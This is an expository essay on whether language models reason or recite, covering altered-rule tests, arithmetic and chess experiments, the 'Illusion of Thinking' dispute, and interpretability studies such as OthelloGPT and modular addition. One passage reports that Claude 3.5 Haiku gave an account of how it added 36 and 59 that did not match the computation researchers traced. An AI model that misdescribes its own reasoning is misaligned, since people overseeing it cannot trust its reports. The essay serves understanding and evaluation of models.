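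Sometimes an examiner can make the altered problem easier than the original, so that extra difficulty can't explain a wrong answer. In an old puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one of the three, and the solution takes seven crossings. If the examiner changes the boat so that it holds everything, one crossing is enough. A model that still lists seven is repeating the familiar solution.

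### Base 9, swapped chess pieces and Python that counts from one

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), the best-known study of altered problems, Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of eleven tasks and told the models exactly what the new rules were. One task was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than 10.

In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and the second column counts nines. To add 46 and 35, we start with the first column, where 6 + 5 makes eleven. That is one nine and two left over, so we write 2 and carry 1. In the second column, 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8, so the answer is 82. We can check this in base 10, where the two numbers are 42 and 32 and their sum, 74, is eight nines and two. Someone who adds as usual gets 81, which is also a valid base-9 number, so the mistake can't be seen from the answer alone.

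In the chess task, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, and the model had to say whether a four-move opening was legal. A knight that starts on f1 can go to g3 but not to f3, where players often move a knight in normal games. The programming task used an invented language, ThonPy, identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero. So "qrstu"[4] gives "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy.

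Wu and colleagues also wrote a simple comprehension check for each task, to see whether the model had registered the new rule. For base 9 they asked for the next number after a given one, and for chess they asked where the knights and bishops start. GPT-4, in its version of March 2023 and with a prompt to think step by step, scored as follows:

| Task | Usual rules | Changed rules | Comprehension check, changed rules |
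|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers (base 10, then base 9) | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Judging whether an opening is legal | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Predicting what a program outputs | 74% | 25% | 91% |

Half of the openings were legal, so 54 per cent is little better than guessing. The high scores on the checks make it unlikely that the model had missed the instructions. Extra difficulty doesn't explain the pattern well either, because GPT-4 scored 60 per cent in base 8 and 74 per cent in base 16, both further from base 10 than base 9. Familiarity is a more likely explanation, since programmers write about bases 8 and 16 far more often than about base 9.

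Other results in the same paper suggest that GPT-4 did more than recite. When the prompt included sixteen worked examples, its accuracy at base-9 addition rose from 39 to 88 per cent. A model with no general procedure for addition could hardly have gained so much from so few examples. Models that did better under the usual rules also tended to do better under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite, in proportions that vary by task.

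They also consider whether people would do worse under unfamiliar rules. They guess that people might if hurried, but not with ample time to think and revise. They didn't test this, and the comparison depends on what counts as ample time for a program. The 2023 models had little room to revise, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working before it answers.

The models in this experiment are now more than three years old, and evidence about their successors comes mostly from other tests. A chatbot that can run code can avoid doing the arithmetic itself, because Python converts a base-9 number with one instruction, int("46", 9). The closest recent test is *The Illusion of What If* (2026), which gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and four other models open-ended questions about what would follow if some fact about the world were different. All six were far from perfect, and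 all did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms often govern the consequences. These questions have no single correct answer, so we can't infer from the results how the same models would do in base 9.

In a harder kind of alteration, the model has to work out the new rule itself. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), Jin, Luo and colleagues showed eight models short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games played under partly invented rules, and asked them to state the rules. One chess piece, for instance, moved any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified more than 90 per cent of the normal rules. On one of the invented chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55 to 65 per cent, while the reasoning models they were compared with scored below 25 per cent.

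Jin and colleagues infer that writing out reasoning steps can hurt performance, because an early wrong guess about the rule carries over into everything that follows. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the DeepSeek reasoning model was a smaller version with 32 billion parameters, and the ordinary DeepSeek model is about twenty times larger. GPT-4o also judged whether answers matched the true rule, although it was one of the eight models being tested. The study is a reason to tell a chatbot which rules apply rather than leave it to work them out from examples, but it doesn't establish that reasoning models are worse at finding rules.

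### Common tasks and likely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the training method to predict where models would fail. (Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction.) They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better on tasks that are common in that text. They also expected it to do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer and likelihood is irrelevant to it.

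In one task, GPT-4 had to decode messages in which each letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is a traditional way to hide spoilers and punchlines online, and it appears in internet text over 100 times as often as a shift of 12, though the two are equally easy to undo. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but when the same sentence had a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is more misleading than gibberish would be because it is fluent English and roughly the right length.

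Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which is not a standard conversion, it answered 457.6 instead of the correct 490.2.

The experiments on likely answers are stronger evidence because they change neither the task nor the instructions. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. It reversed lists of words correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was likely and 53 per cent when it was unlikely. Reversing a list takes the same steps whatever the words are, so harder steps cannot explain the difference.

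This means errors in rulings should be most common where the correct answer is surprising. Whether a player can castle when the rook is under attack is such a case if most people who write about it say no. People are also most likely to ask about such cases.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and report in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that one of the two effects almost disappeared. Earlier models had been much worse at forming an acronym from the second letter of each word than from the first, but o1-preview scored 99.9 and 100 per cent on the two tasks. A difference returned only on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

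o1-preview still did better when the answer was likely. On the shift ciphers, it decoded 92 per cent of the messages with the likeliest content and 47 per cent of those with the least likely. It also tended to write more tokens of working for the unlikely ones, which suggests they were harder for it. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding components that don't involve probabilities, such as a module that runs Python code, and many chatbots now have one. A program that shifts letters works equally well on likely and unlikely sentences, so the weakness is most likely to matter when a chatbot answers without such a tool. How large the weakness still is in the reasoning models of 2026 is an open question.

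### School arithmetic with one useless detail

GSM8K contains more than 8,000 primary-school arithmetic word problems, which developers used for years to demonstrate what their models could do. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 of these problems into templates and used a program to change the names and numbers, producing 50 versions of each. They then tested 25 models on the 5,000 new problems. In a further set, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

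In their best-known example, a boy called Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since the small ones still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
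|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 63% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 95% | 66% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models do not reason logically and instead try to reproduce the steps of solutions in their training data. The results with new names and numbers only weakly support such a broad claim. GPT-4o's score did not fall, and o1-mini's rose slightly. Many of the smaller models lost a few points, but their original scores came from only 100 problems and are uncertain by three or four points. The researchers' significance test treated those original scores as exact. They concede in an appendix that the drops would not be statistically significant under the assumptions a group of critics prefers.

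Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models, using a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, which the original paper had denied, and small models often make mistakes with large numbers. When the researchers accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

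Długosz and colleagues then tried to find out what had gone wrong in each of the eight models. One did much better when it wrote a short program and left the calculation to Python, so its weakness was arithmetic. Another improved when the prompt made it list the known quantities first. Only two models left them with no explanation except reliance on learned patterns. They tested no newer models and none with more than 30 billion parameters. But GPT-4o and o1-mini had already shown no drop in 2024, so there is little reason to expect one in the stronger models that followed.

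The irrelevant clause, however, lowered the scores in the table by 19 to 67 points compared with the original problems, which is far too much to be chance. Harder arithmetic isn't the cause, since the correct calculation is unchanged. Mirzadeh and colleagues placed eight worked solutions of the same problem, without the extra clause, before the question, but this hardly helped most of the better models.

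It is less clear what the failure shows. School problems rarely mention anything that the solution doesn't need, so a reader may reasonably take every detail as a hint, and some of the clauses could plausibly affect the answer. The question in one problem is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins", and a careful person might wonder whether to leave out the donated items. Other clauses are clearly irrelevant. In one problem, a shopper buys school supplies at stated prices, and the reader is also told that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. The correct bill is $291, but o1-preview applied last year's discount and answered $261.90.

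The effect was smaller in o1-preview than in GPT-4o. It is hard to tell from the original examples how much of it remains in 2026, because Oliver's kiwis have appeared in so many articles and discussions that a model may now have memorised the correct answer. A new test would need new clauses, and preferably a group of people answering the same questions.

The practical lesson still holds for someone who wants a ruling, because real questions include irrelevant details far more often than school problems do. A player asking whether castling is legal might mention that the rook is under attack, that the clock is running low and that the opponent has just offered a draw, none of which affects the answer.

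### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Most of these experiments change a problem, but Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks and colleagues compared two kinds of question about the same concept in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They point out that an exam needs only a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who can explain a concept properly can usually apply it too. If models misunderstand things in ways that people don't, a correct explanation is much weaker evidence of understanding. The researchers call correct answers without understanding "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

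"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that it didn't.

The models defined concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, they misclassified more than a quarter of the examples, when guessing would misclassify half. They also failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce or edit an example of the concept.

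The result matters for rulings because people often check a chatbot by asking it to state the rule. A chatbot could quote the Laws of Chess on castling word for word and then wrongly rule that White may not castle because Black attacks the rook. The training data is full of definitions but may not include a particular application. An examiner therefore learns more from a chatbot's rulings on ten varied positions than from a perfect statement of the rule.

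The study can tell us only so much about subjects with fixed rules. People can disagree about whether a sentence is a good analogy or an instance of some psychological bias, so some of the "errors" may be disagreements with the graders. The comparison with people is also partly an assumption, and arbiters know that players can recite a rule and still break it. All the models date from early 2025 or before. DeepSeek-R1, the one reasoning model among the seven, still misapplied many concepts. But in a separate check of whether models accept their own examples, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini rarely contradicted themselves, while GPT-4o often did. The kind of inconsistency shown in the rhyme example was therefore already much rarer in some reasoning models.

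### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), an Apple paper that shares several authors with *GSM-Symbolic*, kept the rules of each puzzle fixed and made the puzzle bigger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The same short procedure works for any number of discs, but the shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and taking pairs of people across a river.

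The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked each one. The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, in two cases using an ordinary version of the same model. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

Two further findings made the paper famous. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. The models also failed at about the same size when the prompt included the complete procedure for the Tower of Hanoi. Many commentators took these findings as proof that reasoning models do not reason.

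Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus listed as a co-author. It made three objections: the longest solutions did not fit into the permitted output, some of the river puzzles had no solution, and models could solve large Tower of Hanoi puzzles if allowed to answer with a program. Lawsen later explained that he had meant the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. The objections still deserve an answer, because each concerns something other than reasoning that could have lowered the scores.

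The objection about length is correct only for the largest puzzles. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 6,400 moves. That is enough for twelve discs, which need 4,095 moves, but not for thirteen, which need 8,191. We therefore can't infer anything about reasoning from failures with thirteen or more discs. But the models' scores had already collapsed by about ten discs, where the answer would have fitted easily.

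A related explanation, that occasional errors add up over many moves, fits the results better. Models sometimes described the pattern and then stopped, saying that the full list would be too long. But even a model that continues needs only a tiny error rate to fail. If it gets each move right with a probability of 99.9 per cent, independently of the others, it completes 1,023 moves without an error 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it does so about once in 29,000 attempts. We should therefore expect a sudden fall to zero from a system that follows the right procedure slightly unreliably. This would also explain why supplying the procedure didn't help, since the models probably knew it already.

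The objection about the river puzzles is right. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, and the Apple researchers marked the models wrong for failing to solve it. But the models also failed with three pairs, which takes only eleven moves, while one of them solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles that need 31. The Apple researchers suggested that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, an explanation that fits what McCoy and colleagues found about uncommon tasks.

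On the third objection, models did write correct programs for the Tower of Hanoi when asked. But that program is among the most common exercises in programming textbooks, so the models may have recalled it from their training data. Either way, their success shows that a model can supply a correct method, and that a user who needs a thousand correct moves is better off asking for the program.

Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the experiments for their paper *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When given only solvable river puzzles, reasoning models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. The models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could give the solution in parts. The reported failure on large river puzzles therefore came from an error in the test, but the difficulty with long solutions was at least partly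 real.

The same difficulty appears in puzzles that aren't in any textbook. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used a program to generate tasks that people find easy but tedious, and to make them longer or more complex. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1, could not solve any of the tasks once they were long or complex enough. Newer models should get further before they fail, because they make fewer slips and can write more, but the limit is unlikely to disappear in a system that has some chance of error at each step it writes out. Whether a ruling can be trusted therefore depends on the length of the case as well as the rule. A model that correctly rules on a move in a clearly described position may still go wrong if it first has to follow 80 moves to work out the position.

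### Chess positions turned round or never seen before

Some changes to a chess position leave its value exactly the same. *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, brought one experiment with such a change to a wide audience. It reports that ChatGPT changed its evaluation by about 25 pawns after a 90-degree rotation of the board. The revised version of the underlying study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), gives a different account. The researchers turned the board by 180 degrees, not 90, and the average of 25 pawns is misleading.

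Researchers took random chess positions, removed the pawns (which move in only one direction) and rotated each board 180 degrees, so that a piece on a1 ended up on h8. This keeps the pieces in the same relation to one another, so a consistent player should judge both positions alike. Six models evaluated 500 pairs. The researchers counted two evaluations as consistent if they differed by no more than the value of three pawns, roughly that of a knight.

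No model was consistent on more than 10.6 per cent of the pairs. GPT-5.1 had a large average error because it gave ordinary scores to most of the turned positions, so its errors on them counted. Other models often refused to answer or announced a forced checkmate, and those pairs did not count towards their averages. GPT-5.1 was therefore not clearly worse than the rest.

The refusals are more relevant here than the evaluations because a position is either legal or illegal. The models refused to evaluate 1,367 turned positions, and in 1,324 of these cases they justified the refusal by wrongly claiming that the position was illegal or impossible. In 818 cases they said that one side had more than one king, although each side had exactly one. The models received the positions in a standard notation that lists the pieces row by row, and turning the board puts the kings where they seldom stand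 in real games. Hu and colleagues infer that the models misread the notation. If so, the models failed before they could apply any rule of chess, as a chatbot does when it misreads a photograph of the board.

The models handled mirroring the board from left to right much better, and three of them were consistent on more than 70 per cent of the pairs. Mirroring can affect play, because it can put the king on d1, from where it cannot castle. In 349 of the 500 pairs, at least one side lost a right to castle, and the researchers kept such a pair only if the chess engine Stockfish still rated the two positions about equally.

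Inconsistency of this kind doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which Stockfish, which is far stronger than any human player, also gave different evaluations to equivalent positions, though it became much more consistent when it searched more deeply. Five of the six language models answered without written reasoning. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoned and was no more reliable on the turned boards, but it is a small, inexpensive model. The effect was strong in these six models at the end of 2025, but we can't infer from them how the best reasoning models of 2026 would do.

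A 2026 study by Pleiss and colleagues, which the Lichess post also describes, used unfamiliar positions instead of turned ones. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5 for the best move in three kinds of position: common openings, openings followed by ten random moves, and boards with pieces scattered at random. When the models answered without written reasoning, they improved greatly on the openings from one generation to the next but hardly at all on the scattered pieces. On those scattered boards, about one in four of their moves was legal, and the legal moves were no better than random ones.

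With a moderate amount of written reasoning, GPT-5 made almost no illegal moves in any of the three conditions. This nearly closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions on legality, which the rules completely determine. Its moves on the scattered boards still lost about three pawns each on average. Some of that loss may come from the positions themselves, since randomly placed pieces are often undefended and a careless move loses more than it would in an opening. Choosing a good move is also harder than choosing a legal one.

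## What researchers find inside the models

A model's answers to altered problems can show that its method is fragile, but they don't show what the method is. Researchers can also study the calculation itself. Because a language model is a program, they can record every number it computes on the way to an answer, change some of them and let the calculation continue. The numbers aren't labeled, so researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out what they stand for and whether the model uses them.

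### How probes and interventions work

A transformer processes text in layers. At each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Suppose researchers want to know whether a network trained on chess games encodes whether Black attacks the square f1. They run thousands of game records through the network and save the activations from one layer. An ordinary chess program labels each position "attacked" or "not attacked". The researchers then train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the activations alone, and test it on games not used to train it.

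The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant. A positive score means "attacked". With only two activations, 3 and 1, weights of 1 and −2 and a constant of 0.5, the score would be 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score rises as the activations move in that direction.

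An accurate probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. The moves of a game determine the position, so a network that merely carries the moves from layer to layer contains information about the position. A complicated probe might even work out the position from the moves on its own. Beckmann and Queloz describe a similar worry about climate models. A trained classifier could find jet streams in a climate model's output even if no variable in the program represents a jet stream, and nobody would say that the program understands jet streams.

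Researchers therefore follow a successful probe with an intervention. They take the direction d that the probe found and push the activations along it:

x′ = x + αd,

where α sets the size of the push. The remaining layers then run as usual. If the chess network uses the information about f1, an edit that makes the probe read "attacked" should turn its ruling on kingside castling from legal to illegal and leave queenside castling alone. When an edit has no effect, the reason is less clear, because the network may hold the same information in another layer.

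### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but working out who holds them requires following every capture.

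In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as "C5", and the model's only task was to predict the next square. The researchers did not give it the rules or any information about the layout of the board. After training, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

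Othello has far too many possible games for the network to have memorised them all. Li and colleagues also trained a copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 per cent. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so some of the test positions may have come up in training, but the sequences had not.

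The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of the squares, while a slightly more complicated, non-linear probe was wrong on only 1.7 per cent in the best layer. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time, but the same kind of non-linear probe was wrong only about 25 per cent of the time on an untrained network with random settings. The comparison with an untrained network is essential because even a random network preserves some information about the board.

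The researchers changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal move as an error. The network averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game could reach, which can't have been in the network's training data.

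Beckmann and Queloz repeat Li's analogy of a crow that listens at the window while two friends play Othello and call out their moves. The crow starts calling out legal moves of its own. The friends find seeds on its perch, laid out like the discs on their board. They rearrange a few seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Finding the seeds corresponds to a successful probe, and rearranging them corresponds to an intervention.

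### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that OthelloGPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The earlier linear probes, whose failure had suggested that the network stored the board nonlinearly, had been looking for black and white discs instead. A direction that means "mine" picks out black discs before Black's moves and white discs before White's. A linear probe for "black" would therefore have to reverse its weights after every turn, but its weights are fixed.

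Linear probes classified the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent when they classified them by colour. These categories also made editing simpler, because adding a single direction to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner or remove it from the board.

| Edit to OthelloGPT's internal board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
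|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards no game could reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |

These results are good evidence that OthelloGPT has an internal model of the board. They also count against the claim that a system trained only to predict sequences cannot form a model of anything beyond the sequences. But OthelloGPT is tiny and plays only one game, on a board it can reconstruct exactly from the moves. Yuan and Søgaard repeated the investigation with several other language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), and Beckmann and Queloz report that these models formed strikingly similar representations of the board.

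The internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues expected the network to work out the board first and then the legal moves. But from about move 30, it often had the correct legal moves before the layer where the whole board became readable. Few squares are empty late in the game, and most of them may be legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Edits to the internal board still changed the predictions at this stage, which suggests that the network uses both the board and simpler cues.

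Researchers later found many such cues. Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, who identified narrow rules that update certain squares only when someone plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are full. Lin and colleagues also found "clock neurons" that track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common at that stage.

### When OthelloGPT breaks the rules

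In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) examined how well the same network follows the rules over a whole game. They sorted illegal moves into three classes: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one on an empty square where it traps nothing, and making a move that only the opponent could legally make.

Averaged over 1,000 games, the probability that OthelloGPT assigns to illegal moves is low for most of the game but reaches 7.1 per cent by move 58. The error rate of 0.01 per cent is consistent with this because it counts only the most probable move. A program that draws moves at random according to their probabilities would break the rules far more often than one that always plays the most probable move.

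Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three classes. Cao and colleagues also tried to detect violations without labelled examples, by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, this detector scored the illegal move higher about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A version that first broke the activations into simpler components reached about 75 per cent. The detector needs the next three moves, so it cannot flag a violation as it happens.

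OthelloGPT's activations therefore contain some sign that a move was illegal. Cao and colleagues left interventions for later work, so it is unknown whether the network uses this sign. The detector often ranks a legal move as more suspicious than an illegal one, which makes it much less useful in practice than a short program that checks the rules.

### Addition on a circle

Researchers have reconstructed one network's method almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours numbered 0 to 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps around to 13.

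The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It had memorised these after about 1,400 passes, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low for thousands more passes before rising to nearly 100 per cent at around the 10,000th. Researchers call a delayed jump like this grokking.

The method the network learned treats each number as a rotation. For a chosen whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The number a becomes the angle wa, which the network stores as its sine and cosine. The network then combines two numbers with identities from school trigonometry:

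cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These give the position after both rotations. A full turn returns to the starting point, so the network never needs a separate step to subtract 113. It then scores every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. One frequency is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high. For 55 + 71 with k = 14, the correct answer, 13, scores 1 and the wrong answer 21 scores 0.998. With k = 35, however, 21 scores −0.99. The network added up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 13 totals 5 and 21 totals about 1.4.

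Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output worsened performance, while removing everything else improved it, reducing the loss by 70 per cent. Such tests are much stronger evidence than a probe, because they show which parts the network relies on.

The researchers also found that the circular method took shape gradually before the jump, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the scores on unseen sums hardly changed. The scores rose only as the network discarded its memorised answers. A network can therefore have a partly formed general method while still scoring poorly on tests. Training included a penalty on large internal numbers, which favoured the compact circular method. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never made the jump.

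Other networks may solve the same problem differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to qualitatively different mechanisms. But sometimes a method only looks different. Networks that multiply on the clock seemed to need a messy mixture of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that their method is simple. They use exponents to turn multiplication into addition. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. As with "mine" and "yours", the method looked messy because researchers were searching for the wrong pattern, in this case one suited to addition.

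### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

A commercial chatbot learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training data. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, added 36 and 59.

Models store many features in overlapping groups of neurons, so the researchers first had to separate them. The usual method is to train a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. To see what each feature responded to, they plotted its activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then drew a graph of which features influenced which others.

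The graph contained two main parallel paths. One estimated the sum, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other used only the last digits, like an entry in a table where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, and Claude answered 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They found no sign of this method in the graph. They suggest that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating the explanations people write, but learns to do arithmetic through a separate process. The answer was still correct, so an inaccurate explanation doesn't show that a ruling is wrong.

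The last-digit feature was also active in texts with no visible sum. In a table of astronomical observations, the model predicted that a measurement starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45, because earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model also predicted the year of an academic article from its volume number, 36, and the journal's approximate founding date. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Memorising the string "36 + 59 = 95" would not explain why the model used the same feature in all these places.

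These tracings give an incomplete picture. The Anthropic researchers say that their method cannot show how the model selects which earlier tokens to attend to, and that some of their other interventions worked only at unnaturally high strength. They also traced an answer that the model gave at once. A reasoning model can write out the schoolbook steps and read its own working, so it may add long numbers differently.

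### Arithmetic as a collection of rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported a similar patchwork in other language models. They looked for the neurons that mattered most to simple sums and sorted them by the pattern each responded to. Some neurons favour results in a certain range, and others favour results with a particular remainder or sequence of digits. One neuron raises the scores of answers such as "5" and "005", and they class it partly as a cue for results from 4 to 6. No single neuron does the sum. The model gives the correct answer because more of these heuristics, or rules of thumb, support it than support any other answer.

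This method lies between memorising and calculating. It works on sums the model has never seen, but no single procedure guarantees the result. Its mistakes should also follow a recognisable pattern. If the approximate path in Claude had produced 89 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and the answer would have been off by exactly ten.

A patchwork of this kind may also help explain why GPT-4 did so much worse in base 9. In base 10, a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 8 ends in 4, but in base 9 it ends in 5. A stored table of last digits for base 10 is useless in base 9, while someone who understands carrying can adjust. Nobody traced GPT-4's computation on that task, so this is only a plausible explanation.

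### Program states in a model trained on code

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), Charles Jin and Martin Rinard looked inside a language model for an internal model of what a program does. Their study bears on Bender and Koller's argument that a model cannot learn what Java code does from the code alone. They trained the model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid with commands such as "move" and "turn right". Ahead of each program, the training text showed several pairs of grids, one from before the program ran and one from after, but never the robot's position in between.

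As the trained model wrote new programs one command at a time, a probe could read from its activations the state the robot would be in at that point, such as which way it would be facing. The probe became more accurate during training, as the model got better at writing correct programs.

Jin and Rinard also tested whether the probe was computing the robot's states itself from a record of the commands. They gave the commands new meanings, so that "turn right" might stand for a different action, and trained new probes to read the states that would follow. If the original probe had been computing the states itself, the new probes should have been about as accurate, but they did clearly worse. The model's activations were therefore better suited to the commands' original meanings.

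Jin and Rinard's study shows that a model can represent steps that nobody described to it, not just the results in its training text. The evidence that the model uses these representations is weaker than in the Othello work, because the researchers changed the probe's task rather than editing the model's activations. The study also doesn't directly refute Bender and Koller, who accepted unit tests as partial grounding, because the grids served the same purpose as those tests.

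### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

Keyon Vafa and colleagues have produced the best evidence that accurate prediction can hide a poor internal model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always gave turns that a driver could legally make. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes included streets that don't exist and some that would have to pass over others.

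A model can easily pass a next-turn test without a good map, because most junctions in a street grid allow the same few turns. Vafa and colleagues therefore used stricter tests. If two routes end at the same junction and have the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If they end at different junctions, it should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. Models with nearly perfect next-turn scores often failed these tests. Forced detours also caused problems, although a model trained on random routes handled them much better than one trained on the shortest routes.

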